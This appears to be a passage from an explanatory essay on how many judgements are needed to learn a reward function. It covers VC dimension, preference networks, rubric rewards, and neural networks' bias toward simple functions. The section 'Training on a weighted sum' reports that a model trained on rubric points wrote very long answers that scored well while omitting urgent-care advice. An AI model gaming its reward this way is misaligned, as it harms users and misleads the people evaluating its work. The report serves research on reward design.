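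If a reward is wrong about more than a share ε of replies, it agrees with one random judgement with probability below 1 − ε, and with all m judgements with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are at most |H| such rewards, so the chance that any of them fits the whole record is below |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives the formula.

To use it for ten features, we need the size of each class. For weighted sums with a cut-off, the exact number is known only up to nine features. Xie (2026), in *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval*, proved that 2 × C(2^n − 1, n) becomes an excellent approximation as n grows. It is still poor at nine features, where it gives more than 80 times the true number. For ten features it is safer to use an upper limit from the 1960s, which Xie also quotes:

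2 × [C(2^n − 1, 0) + C(2^n − 1, 1) + … + C(2^n − 1, n)]

For three features this gives 128, compared with the true 104. For ten it gives about 6.7 × 10^23.

Adding a feature squares the number of Boolean rewards and, for the same reason, at most squares the number of monotone ones. There are about 2.9 × 10^41 monotone rewards for nine features, so the number for ten is at most the square of that.

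| Assumption (n = 10, ε = δ = 0.05) | Number of rewards | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 × 10^308 | 14,256 |
| Monotone | at most 8.2 × 10^82 | 3,879 |
| Weighted sum with a cut-off | at most 6.7 × 10^23 | 1,158 |
| Conjunction | 59,050 | 280 |
| At most three features matter | 26,632 | 264 |
| Only the number of features matters | 2,048 | 213 |

(A rougher limit for weighted sums, 2^(n²), gives about 1,450 examples.)

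The formula uses the logarithm of the count, so enormous differences in count between classes lead to much smaller differences in the number of judgements. That number is always enough, but it can be far more than necessary. Without any assumption, the formula gives about 14,260 judgements, although there are only 1,024 profiles. Someone who could choose the replies would need to judge each profile only once. Even random sampling would usually need fewer judgements than the formula gives. If all profiles are equally common, about 3,070 random replies cover 95% of them on average, and the observer can simply remember the labels. This is also fewer than the formula gives for monotone rewards.

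Well-chosen examples narrow down the possible rewards much more efficiently than random ones. For a weighted sum of n features with a cut-off, the smallest set of labelled profiles that singles out one reward has at most 2n members on average, or 20 for ten features. Xie proved that this average is very close to 2n for large n. However, choosing these examples requires already knowing the reward.

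The guarantee covers only replies drawn in the same way as those in the record. If accuracy and citations always occur together in the sample, "good if accurate" and "good if it cites a source" both remain after the 280 judgements for a conjunction. The formula correctly guarantees that both will do well on more replies like these, but it does not cover false replies with citations.

The same problem arises with rare cases. If one reply in a thousand is accurate but unsourced, a candidate can be wrong about every such reply and still meet the 95% standard. Lowering ε to 0.001 would rule this out but raise the number of examples needed for conjunctions from 280 to about 14,000.

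The guarantee also fails if the right reward is outside the class, and an observer may not be able to tell this from the record. Suppose a rater's reward is "good if accurate or sourced", and the record lists 110 and 011 as good and 000 as bad. The only conjunction that fits is "good if polite", although this rater doesn't care about politeness. If the rater also judged a 101 reply, they would call it good, and the observer would then see that no conjunction fits. Whether people's preferences belong to any of these classes is an empirical question.

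### VC dimension

The formula doesn't help when a class has infinitely many members. If accuracy and politeness vary by degree instead of being yes/no features, every change in the weights can produce a different reward, so ln|H| is infinite. The count is then usually replaced by the *Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension*, or VC dimension.

A class of rules *shatters* a set of cases if it contains a rule for every possible way of labelling them, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, explain the idea with a story about Alice, who has a theory of how people choose, and Bob, who edits a journal. Alice gives a subject a list of choices and shows that her theory can explain the answers. Bob suspects that she picked questions for which her theory could have explained any answers. The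 VC dimension of her theory is the length of the longest list for which it could explain any answers.

Weighted sums with a cut-off shatter the four profiles 000, 100, 010 and 001, meaning they can produce every possible labelling of the four. The total for 000 is always 0, so the cut-off decides its label. Each of the other three profiles has a single feature, whose weight can be set to put the total on either side of the cut-off. No set of five profiles can be shattered, so the VC dimension is 4 for three features, and it is n + 1 for n features.

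With ten features, the VC dimension of weighted sums is 11. It is also 11 for rewards that depend only on the number of features present, although there are only 2,048 of these, compared with at least 10^17 weighted sums. The two classes are equally flexible by this measure, so the count makes weighted sums look harder to learn than they are. Monotone rewards are much more flexible, with a VC dimension of 252. None of the 252 profiles with exactly five features contains all the features of another, so a monotone reward can label them in any way. With no assumption about the reward, the VC dimension is 1,024.

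A class is learnable, in the sense that some finite number of examples is enough whatever the right reward is and however the cases arise, exactly when its VC dimension is finite. Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, summarise what is known about the number. With VC dimension d, the best possible method needs on the order of

(1/ε) × (d + ln(1/δ))

examples. A method that picks any candidate that fits the record may need somewhat more, because its guarantee multiplies d by ln(1/ε). For weighted sums on ten features, with ε = δ = 0.05, the expression comes to 280, but the true number could be several times larger or smaller because the result leaves out a constant factor.

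Chase and Prasad also show that a plausible assumption may help very little. They study people who choose between plans that pay different amounts in each of T periods. If each period can have any weight, the VC dimension is between T − 1 and T + 1. The same bounds apply if later periods must count for less. If the weights follow a specific formula, such as the discount factor γ raised to the number of periods, the VC dimension grows only with the logarithm of T.

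### Learning preferences from choices

Economists have used VC dimension to work out which theories of choice an observer could learn from data. Basu and Echenique consider bets whose payoff depends on which of several states of the world is true. Under expected utility, the standard theory, a person assigns one probability to each state and prefers the bet with the higher average payoff. People often depart from this theory by preferring bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, so economists have proposed more flexible theories.

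| Theory | How a person values a bet | VC dimension with 10 states |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Average payoff under one set of probabilities | 10 |
| Choquet expected utility | A kind of average in which the beliefs need not add up like probabilities | at least 252 |
| Max–min expected utility | The lowest average payoff under several sets of probabilities | infinite |

With ten states, 11 choices are enough to make expected utility falsifiable, whichever questions Alice picks. Choquet expected utility needs more than 250, and with 20 states it needs more than 180,000. Choquet beliefs give a number to every set of states, and the only restriction is that a set can't have a lower number than a smaller set inside it. Ten states form 252 sets of five, the same number as for monotone rewards. None of these sets contains another, so they can have any numbers.

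Max–min expected utility with three or more states can't be learned from any finite number of choices. It becomes learnable if the observer limits how complicated the person's set of probabilities can be. Basu and Echenique warn that counting parameters can't replace this analysis, because some theories with one parameter have infinite VC dimension. They assume throughout that people value money in proportion to its amount. Without that assumption, all these VC dimensions would be higher.

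Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, ask instead whether an observer's best guess approaches the person's true preference as the number of choices grows. In their model, the options vary continuously, and the person must pick one of two and cannot declare a tie. Someone indifferent between all the options could make any series of choices, so the observer has to rule out total indifference in advance.

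Chambers and colleagues narrow the possible preferences with a condition called local strictness. Whenever a person finds x at least as good as y, they must strictly prefer some option very close to x over some option very close to y. This rules out regions where the person is indifferent among all the options. If the observer also asks about options close to every possible option, any two different preferences that satisfy the condition will eventually lead to different choices.

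Local strictness is still not enough. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, a person always prefers the larger one, and the observer never asks about 0 itself. After any number of choices, the record also fits someone who likes 0 as much as 1, as long as their liking falls to its lowest point before the smallest number in the record and rises from there. To prevent this, the class of possible preferences must be *closed*, which means that a series of preferences in the class can't approach one outside it. Chambers and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, the preferences that fit the record all approach the same one as the record grows. For shoppers, one suitable class is the preferences that always favour more of every good and meet a mild consistency requirement.

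The method works because nearby options can substitute for one another. Yes/no features don't allow this because a reply either has a source or lacks one, so the only option close enough to 110 to ask about is 110 itself.

The result also holds when people make mistakes. The observer picks the preference that contradicts the fewest choices. That preference approaches the true one as long as the person picks the better option more than half the time. The raters who mostly trusted false citations would not meet this condition. The observer doesn't need to know how often mistakes happen. If the VC dimension is finite, Chambers and colleagues also give an upper limit on the number of choices required. The limit is proportional to 1/r², so halving r quadruples it. Here r is the smallest gap between how often the true preference agrees with the person's choices and how often a seriously wrong one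 does.

In *Recovering Utility*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2023) show that an observer can have exactly the right preference ranking at every stage and still report a series of utility functions (the economist's version of reward functions) that never approaches the right one. This can happen even when, in theory, only one utility function, apart from its scale, represents the preference. They prove that the problem disappears for a wide range of theories when the options are sums of money and people always prefer more.

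### Conditional preference networks

A weighted sum requires each feature to have the same effect in every reply, which can be too strict. For example, citing a source may improve an accurate reply but make a false one worse by making it more convincing, and a single weight for sources can't represent both effects.

A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, can represent preferences about one feature that depend on other features. It has a table for each feature that shows which value is better, all else being equal. The features that this depends on, if any, are called its parents. In this example, accurate is always better than inaccurate, and polite is always better than impolite. Having a source is better if the reply is accurate and worse if it isn't. This takes four statements, one for accuracy, one for politeness and two for sources.

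To compare two replies, we look for a chain of single improvements from one to the other. Removing the citation from the Sydney reply (011) improves it and gives 010. Correcting the city improves it again and gives 110, so the Canberra reply is better. Some pairs have no such chain, and the network doesn't rank them. For example, a blunt, correct reply without a source (100) is better than the Sydney reply in one way and worse in another.

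Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles (2018), in *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks*, calculated how much data such networks need. They assume that the dependencies never form a loop, so the features can be put in an order where each one depends only on earlier ones. The first then needs one statement, the second up to two, the third up to four, and so on, for a total of

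1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1

This is also the VC dimension when the number of parents is unlimited. If each feature has at most k parents, the largest network has (n − k) × 2^k + 2^k − 1 statements, and Alanazi and colleagues prove that the VC dimension is at least that number. Earlier work had shown that the VC dimension grows roughly as n × 2^k.

| Most parents per feature (k) | VC dimension for ten features |
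|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | at least 19 |
| 2 | at least 35 |
| 3 | at least 63 |
| no limit | 1,023 |

The exponential growth comes from the number of parents (the other features that a given feature depends on), so preferences over many features can be easy to learn if each feature has only a few parents.

These figures apply only to comparisons between outcomes that differ in a single feature. Alanazi and colleagues suggest that such comparisons are often easier to make. Someone who can't choose between two laptops with different advantages may choose easily when the laptops differ in only one feature. But many real choices involve several features at once. The Canberra and Sydney replies differ in both accuracy and sources, so the observer would have to ask about a reply in between, such as the Sydney reply without its citation.

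## Whether real preferences have the assumed structure

Developers of language models now build some rewards directly from yes/no features, so they have to choose a structure explicitly. Their experiments give some evidence about which structures work. Studies of human choices give more direct evidence about whether people's preferences are simple enough to learn from a small record.

### Rubric rewards

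In a *rubric reward*, the features are criteria for a good reply to a particular prompt. A second language model, the judge, checks which ones a reply meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts. The usual formula for combining the judge's verdicts is a normalised weighted sum:

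r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_k c_k) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_k)

Here c is 1 if the reply meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the criterion's weight. Gunjal and colleagues used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a common mistake.

Suppose accuracy is essential, and politeness and sources are both important. The weights add up to 2.4.

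| Reply | Accurate (1.0) | Polite (0.7) | Cites a source (0.7) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt, correct, no source (100) | yes | no | no | 1.0 / 2.4 = 0.42 |
| Polite, false, with a citation (011) | no | yes | yes | 1.4 / 2.4 = 0.58 |

The false reply scores higher, even though accuracy has the largest weight. To prevent this, accuracy would have to weigh more than all the other criteria combined. That is hard to arrange in a long rubric, where four optional criteria at 0.3 each total 1.2 and already outweigh an essential one.

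Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole list and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, which they describe as easier to control but potentially brittle.

### Training on a weighted sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested whether a language model learns to make up for missed essentials with easier points. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a weighted sum of medical criteria. They then measured coverage, which was the model's score on detailed rubrics like those used in training. They also measured appropriateness, which was its score on separate criteria written by physicians, such as whether the answer clearly tells someone to seek emergency care. A language model gave both scores.

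Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with about 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. Much of this is due to the reward. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

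They then kept the criteria and changed how the reward combined them. In one version, they sorted the criteria into groups, and a reply earned a group's points only if it met every criterion in the group. In another, they rewrote each group as one description with a failure clause, which cancelled the group's points if, for example, the reply delayed urgent care.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
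|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with a lower length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Groups that must all hold, original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Groups that must all hold, rewritten with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, while changing the weights recovered none. A single overall score did just as well as grouping, so the result is stronger evidence against adding up separate criteria than for requiring all of them. Giving partial credit for each group also made little difference (36.3). Every trained version in the table remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The groups' points still add up, so a long answer can make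 up for failing one group by satisfying others.

The results also varied by subject. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points. In creative and other writing, training on the weighted sum raised appropriateness by 16 points, so adding up criteria may suit some tasks.

With grouping, the reward is no longer a weighted sum. For instance, two groups can produce the earlier rule "good if accurate and polite, or sourced and short".

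### Vetoes and item-response weights

Rubric methods also combine criteria in other ways. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) lists one that multiplies the scores of successive reasoning steps, so a zero on any step makes the total zero.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, compute a weighted sum but replace it with zero if the reply fails an essential criterion or only partly meets two or more of them. If accuracy is the only essential criterion, the polite false reply gets 0 and the blunt correct one keeps its 0.42.

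A model trained with this method to answer questions about images averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on 15 benchmarks, using three different sets of training data. Training that rewarded only a correct final answer averaged 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4. The method also changed how the judge checks each criterion, so we cannot tell from these gains how much the veto contributed.

A weighted sum can closely approximate a veto on yes/no criteria. If the reward has a cut-off, a large enough weight on each essential criterion has the same effect as a veto. Without a cut-off, the main difference is that all failing replies get the same score under a veto, while under a weighted sum their scores still depend on the other criteria.

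Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, borrow a method from exam design. They treat each criterion as an exam question, with a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply it separates good replies from poor ones. The chance that a reply of quality z meets the criterion is

P(meets it) = F(a(z − b))

where F is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The reward is the value of z that best explains the full pattern of verdicts, combined with a prior that favours middling quality. Meeting one more criterion always raises this reward, so it is monotone, but the size of the increase can depend on the other verdicts.

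The choice of F determines whether the resulting ranking is additive. A logistic curve ranks replies by a weighted sum, with each criterion's discrimination as its weight. Yazdani and colleagues use the cumulative normal curve, which has a very similar shape but doesn't give a fixed weighted sum. When they made all the discriminations equal, the logistic curve tied every pair of medical replies that met the same number of criteria, while the normal curve separated 83.3% of them.

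Training Qwen3.5-4B on their reward produced replies that met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than training it on the weighted sum did. On two other models the differences were −0.2 and +0.1 points, and each result comes from a single training run. The test counts the criteria a reply meets, so it cannot show whether people would prefer the replies. The method also assumes that all criteria measure one underlying quality, so it would count politeness and a citation as evidence in favour of the Sydney reply.

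### Equal weights and unequal influence

A designer who wants the criteria to count equally may not get that result. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the correct ranking by the number of criteria each reply meets, which puts it in the earlier class where only the number of features matters. The judge gives each criterion a continuous score based on its confidence that the reply meets it. The gap between the average scores for replies that meet a criterion and replies that don't had a mean of about 22 and a standard deviation of about 9 across criteria.

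The gap is therefore about 31 for a criterion one standard deviation above average and about 13 for a criterion one standard deviation below. Meeting one criterion of the first kind can outweigh meeting two of the second, whose gaps total about 26, even though the formula gives all three equal weight.

Fan and colleagues tried to correct this by using the true labels to rescale every gap to the same size. The reward then ranked all the replies correctly in 70.3% of groups, down from 75.3%, partly because stretching a small gap also magnifies the judge's errors on that criterion. So the judge can change the ranking even when the formula is exactly what the designer intended.

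### Interactions in human judgement

Moral psychologists have tested whether the effect of one feature of an act depends on another, using versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person saves several others. In *Pushing Moral Buttons* (2009), Greene and colleagues varied two features: whether the agent used personal force, such as pushing the victim, and whether the death was a means of saving the others or a side effect. Personal force made the act seem less acceptable only when the death was a means.

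No single weight for personal force can represent that pattern. A conditional preference network could, because it lets the effect of personal force depend on whether the agent intended the death. In 2022 Bago and colleagues repeated the experiments in 45 countries and found the interaction again in Western countries, but the evidence from the Eastern and Southern groups of countries was inconclusive.

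Accurate predictions alone are weak evidence for either kind of structure. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) added four kinds of information to a reward model: the reply's length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was, and how closely it matched the prompt. All four together improved predictions much more than any one alone, and the best model picked the preferred reply in 83% of pairs. The paper attributes this partly to interactions, but additive features would also predict better together than separately. A proper test would compare a model that allows interactions with one that doesn't.

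An additive model can also fit well when the true values are not additive. Suppose a reply is worth 1 if it is both accurate and sourced, and 0 otherwise, and all four combinations are equally common. The best additive fit gives 0.75 to replies with both features, 0.25 to replies with one, and −0.25 to replies with neither. It explains two thirds of the variation in value, although neither feature is worth anything without the other.

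### How much a short list of principles reproduces

If people's preferences are simple, a short list of principles should be enough to predict their choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for finding such lists. It reverses constitutional AI, in which developers write principles and a language model uses them to judge replies. Here, a language model looks at recorded choices and proposes principles that might explain them. The method keeps the principles, usually five, that predict the most choices, and gives them to a language model that tries to reproduce the recorded choices.

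| Choices to reproduce | GPT-4o without a list | GPT-4o with a list |
|---|---|---|
| General preferences between replies | 72.6% | 68.5% |
| The same preferences with every choice reversed | 26.9% | 66.4% |
| People from one region who preferred a particular model | 58.3% | 77.2% |
| People from another region who disliked a different model | 57.1% | 61.5% |

The first row is weak evidence of how much information the list contains, because GPT-4o did better without it. The model had already learned what people usually like. Reversing the choices gives a more useful test, since the list then has to change the model's usual answers. The list raised agreement from 26.9% to 66.4%, but reversing all of GPT-4o's usual answers would have reached 72.3% without any principles. The figures for the two regional groups come from the same choices that produced their lists, so they may overstate how well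 the lists predict new choices.

Henneking and Beger (2025), in *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment*, tested a case in which a short list of principles determined the choices. They had GPT-4o rewrite replies to follow one of five principles and treated the rewritten replies as preferred. Lists that the method extracted from these choices reproduced 92% to 94% of new choices. On real choices about harmlessness, the lists reproduced only about 61%, and a list of unrelated principles, such as preferring cats to dogs, reproduced 57%.

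In the terms used earlier, a prediction that is right 94% of the time carries about 0.67 bits per choice, and one that is right 61% of the time carries about 0.03. (This assumes that both answers are equally common and errors are equally likely in each direction.)

Some of the real choices that the lists miss may come from close calls or inconsistent raters, so the low score on those choices does not mean that human values are too complicated for a short list. The replies in each pair differed subtly, and Henneking and Beger note that people also struggle to infer which one the raters preferred. On another dataset, where they kept only pairs whose ratings differed by at least two points out of five, the lists reproduced up to 76% of choices, compared with 47% for the unrelated list.

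A high score would not show which principles people used either. Findeis and colleagues point out that quite different lists can fit the same choices equally well. When they extracted six lists from random samples of the general preferences, three included principles favouring verbose or redundant replies, while one included a principle favouring concise replies.

Lists of principles also differ between people. Given three principles drawn from one user's 12 choices, GPT-4o reproduced 93% of those choices. With the same principles, it reproduced only 80% of a second user's choices, compared with 89% when it had no list. Findeis and colleagues picked these two users because their preferences differed, so the result shows that one person's list can fail for another person, but not how often.

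### Inferring values from other values

People care about far more outcomes than they choose between, so any record of their choices leaves out most of their values. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, argues that a system can often infer the missing values from those already known.

De Font-Reaulx opposes the view that human values are too varied and context-dependent to predict. People value fast cars, freedom of speech, national holidays and the survival of tigers, which have nothing obvious in common. A music service can predict what a listener will enjoy because it has data on many similar listeners, but nobody has comparable data about personal situations or catastrophes that have never happened.

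De Font-Reaulx replies that people predict one another's values even in unfamiliar cases. We can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom, without ever having seen the cousin near a scorpion. A scorpion threatens health, and we have good reason to think the cousin values health. In this way, people value many things *instrumentally*, for their effects on other things they value. De Font-Reaulx writes the value of an outcome o as

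V(o) = r(o) + Impact(o, x₁) + Impact(o, x₂) + …

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake. Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value from x, according to the person's beliefs.

For example, suppose Miriam gets a flu vaccine that she believes cuts her risk of flu from 20% to 5%. If having the flu is worth −100 to her and avoiding it is worth 0, the vaccine raises her expected value from −20 to −5, a gain of 15. An observer who knows her beliefs can work backwards from 15 to −100, and then predict how much she would value anything else that lowers her risk. A learner that only records a reward for being vaccinated can't make that prediction.

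The observer has to know what Miriam believes, though. If she thinks the vaccine only cuts her risk from 20% to 15%, a value of 15 implies that flu is worth −300 to her. Her choice to get vaccinated could reflect a strong dislike of flu and little faith in the vaccine, or a milder dislike and more faith. This is a version of the earlier problem of separating a person's reward from how they make decisions.

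The two views imply that a learner would need very different numbers of observations, though De Font-Reaulx does not estimate how many. If every combination of features has its own unpredictable value, ten yes/no features require 1,024 judgements. If three basic values determine the value of every combination, and the observer knows how the person thinks each combination affects them, three exact valuations are enough, provided that none can be worked out from the others. If the person instead judges each combination good or bad by whether its value passes a cut-off, the VC dimension is at most 4.

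The reduction depends on how few basic values there are, which is hard to establish. De Font-Reaulx cites neuroscience research as evidence that the brain calculates expected values. This supports the idea that values are connected, but a person with a thousand basic values could make the same kind of calculation. The scorpion is also an easy case, since almost everyone wants to avoid being stung. Shared values like this help less in predicting whether a particular user wants short or long answers.

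Even a few basic values can make features interact. In the earlier example, a source improves accurate replies but not false ones, perhaps because the person has a simple preference for being able to check whether a claim is true.

### Fitting the wrong structure

A structural assumption gives every reward outside the class a starting weight of zero, which no evidence can raise. If the true reward is outside the class, error-free judgements may eventually contradict every candidate, as they did with the conjunctions earlier. If the observer allows for errors, some candidates always remain, and more data makes the observer increasingly confident in whichever wrong candidate predicts the choices best.

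For example, suppose a reply is worth 4 points to a person if it is both accurate and sourced, and nothing otherwise. The person makes errors according to the formula for reward models, so they choose a reply with both features over one without both about 98% of the time, and are equally likely to choose either reply in any other pair. An observer assumes that each feature adds a fixed number of points and fits the two weights to a record in which all six pairings of the four feature combinations are equally common. As the record grows, both weights approach 1.22.

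| Comparison | Person's choices | Additive model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Both features beat one | 98% | 77% |
| Both features beat neither | 98% | 92% |
| One feature beats neither | 50% | 77% |

The standard error of each weight is about 0.13 with 600 comparisons and about 0.013 with 60,000. The larger sample makes the observer's estimate that accuracy alone is worth 1.22 points look very precise, but accuracy alone is worth nothing to this person.

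The mistake can lead to bad decisions. Suppose an assistant has three drafts, all inaccurate and unsourced, and has time either to fix one feature in each draft or to fix both features in one draft. Under the additive model, the first plan is worth 3 × 1.22 = 3.66 and the second is worth 2.44, so the assistant chooses the first and produces three half-fixed replies. These are worth nothing to the person, who would have given 4 points to one finished reply.

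Checking the model against the record would reveal the problem here. Of the 600 comparisons, 200 are between a reply with one feature and a reply with neither. The model predicts that the reply with one feature will win about 154 of these, but that reply wins about 100.

The check works only if the record contains the right comparisons. If every comparison includes a reply with both features, the fitted weights rise to about 3.33, and each prediction is within two percentage points of the person's actual choices. Yet the model also predicts that the person would choose a reply with one feature over a reply with neither 97% of the time, when the person actually has no preference between the two.

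In this example, the observer can fix the model by adding a third weight for having both features. The fit then gives 0 for accuracy, 0 for sources and 4 for the combination, if the record includes all six kinds of comparison. With ten features, adding a weight for every pair raises the number of weights from 10 to 55. Adding one for every larger combination as well raises it to 1,023, and the structural assumption then no longer rules anything out.

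## How neural networks weight the candidate functions

A structural assumption excludes some rewards but doesn't rank the rest. A *prior* gives every reward a weight before anyone looks at the record. Without these weights, counting the remaining candidates doesn't give their probabilities. For example, four remaining candidates each have a probability of 25% only if they started with equal weight.

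When the record has no errors, updating a prior means dropping the reward functions that contradict the record and rescaling the remaining weights so that they add up to 1. This leaves the ratio between the weights of any two remaining candidates unchanged, so if one ends up more probable than another, it was already more probable in the prior.

A neural network has its own prior over functions. Its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine which function it computes, and many settings of them produce the same function. Developers usually start training from random parameters. If we draw parameters this way many times, some functions come up far more often than others, and we can treat the share of draws that produce a function as its prior probability.

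### A network with three parameters

A network with a single unit is small enough to work out exactly. Leave politeness aside, and write 1 or 0 for whether a reply is accurate and whether it cites a source. The network calls a reply good if

w₁ × accurate + w₂ × sourced + b > 0

We draw w₁, w₂ and b independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In the record, replies with both features are good and replies with neither are bad, which leaves the same four candidates as before. The values of w₁, w₂ and b that produce a given rule form a wedge in three-dimensional space, and its size determines the rule's probability.

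| Candidate | Share of all settings | Probability after the record | With a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good if accurate | 4.8% | 31.5% | 25% |
| Good if it cites a source | 4.8% | 31.5% | 25% |
| Good if accurate or sourced (OR) | 4.2% | 27.4% | 25% |
| Good if accurate and sourced (AND) | 1.5% | 9.6% | 25% |

All four candidates fit the record perfectly, but under the network's weighting "good if accurate" is more than three times as probable as AND. The network computes AND only when neither weight is enough by itself to make a reply good but the two together are, and few settings of the weights meet that condition. The network also gives an accurate reply without a source, a kind nobody has judged, a 59% chance of being good, compared with 50% under a uniform prior.

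Before the record is taken into account, "always good" and "always bad" together take up 55% of the network's settings, although they are only two of the 16 possible rules. No setting produces "good if both or neither", because a single unit can't compute it. Accuracy and sources remain tied because this network treats its two inputs alike.

### The parameter–function map

In *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) studied this kind of prior in a larger network. The *parameter-function map* takes each setting of the parameters to the function the network computes. Their network had seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each and one yes/no output, which makes about 2,000 parameters. Seven inputs give 128 profiles and 2^128 possible functions, and the network could express almost all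 of them. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random parameter settings, without training the network, and counted how often each function appeared.

Under a uniform prior, each function has a probability of 2^−128, or about 3 × 10^−39, so ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same function twice. In the experiment, some functions came up again and again. Ranked from the most frequent to the least, their probabilities followed Zipf's law, in which probability is inversely proportional to rank r:

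P(r) = 1 / (r × ln 2^128) ≈ 1 / (88.7 × r)

This formula gives the most frequent function a probability of 1.1% and the thousandth a probability of about 1 in 89,000. If the law holds for every function, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude, and the 2^64 most probable functions, only one in every 1.8 × 10^19, account for half of the total probability. Most of this range is an extrapolation, since ten billion draws can cover only about the first ten orders of magnitude. Drawing the parameters from different distributions barely changed the curve.

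The frequent functions were all simple. To measure this, Valle Pérez and colleagues wrote each function as a string of 128 outputs and estimated how far a standard compression method could shorten it. They expected the result because of a general upper limit from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

K(f) is the estimated complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f. The highest probability a function can have falls exponentially as its complexity rises. If a is 1, each extra unit of complexity halves this limit, and ten extra units divide it by about a thousand. Simple functions can still be rare, because this is only an upper limit. The theory shows that any bias must stay within the limit, but not that a network must be biased. Other measures of complexity gave similar results, including the length of the shortest expression for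 f using "and", "or" and "not".

### Training on half of the profiles

In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested whether this prior explains how trained networks handle profiles they haven't seen. They again used seven yes/no inputs, this time with a ten-layer network. They picked a target function, trained the network on the function's values for 64 of the 128 profiles and tested it on the other 64.

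There are 2^64 functions that fit such a training set. A learner that gives them equal weight and picks one at random gets half of the unseen profiles right on average, whatever the target. The trained networks did much better than this when the target was simple and poorly when it was very complex.

Some other property of the networks could have caused this, so Mingard and colleagues varied the strength of the bias toward simple functions. In their type of network, drawing the initial parameters from a wider distribution leads to a chaotic regime, in which the bias is weaker. When they increased the standard deviation from 1 to 8, the networks made many more mistakes on simple targets.

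The bias persists in the chaotic regime, where the simplest functions are still about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions grows exponentially with complexity K, roughly as 2^K, which counteracts the bias. Suppose the probability of each function falls as 2^(−αK), where α is the strength of the bias. The last two columns show the combined weight of all functions at each level of complexity, with the weight at K = 0 set to 1.

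| Complexity K | Number of functions | Combined weight, α = 1 | Combined weight, α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 10^6 | 1 | 4 |
| 60 | about 10^18 | 1 | 64 |
| 100 | about 10^30 | 1 | 1,024 |

When α = 1, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is equally probable. Mingard and colleagues found nearly this pattern in the network with the stronger bias. When α is only slightly lower, complex functions dominate because there are so many of them.

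The stronger bias also caused errors. Over 1,000 training runs for each target, the function that the network with this bias found most often was usually simpler than the target. The network with the weaker bias usually found functions that were too complex.

Mingard and colleagues also tested a strict limit on complexity, which is much like a structural assumption. For the learner that picks at random, errors grew in proportion to the limit. For the network with the stronger bias, raising the limit above the complexity of the target made little difference. A suitable prior can therefore have much the same effect as a structural assumption without excluding any function.

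Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) explain in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that when a learner weights the functions unequally, the formula for how many examples are enough uses 1 divided by the prior probability of the right function in place of the number of rewards, |H|. With seven features and a uniform prior, the logarithm in the formula is 88.7 whichever function is right. If the right function has a prior probability of 1.1%, the logarithm is only 4.5.

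### Whether training follows the prior

Developers find useful networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters in the direction that reduces the errors, rather than by drawing parameters at random. The *volume hypothesis* is that training finds functions that work well on new cases mainly because those functions take up more of the parameter space than the alternatives. If so, we can learn most of what we need to know about training by studying random draws.

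Valle Pérez and colleagues found support for this in their small network. For two variants of gradient descent, training found each function about as often as random sampling would, according to an approximate calculation. (They couldn't test ordinary gradient descent, which never reached zero errors on the task.)

Later results conflicted. Peleg and Hein guessed parameters at random until the network fitted up to 32 training examples. The resulting networks did worse on new cases than trained ones. Yang and colleagues, who used much more data and a different method, found that networks with typical parameter settings did about as well as trained ones.

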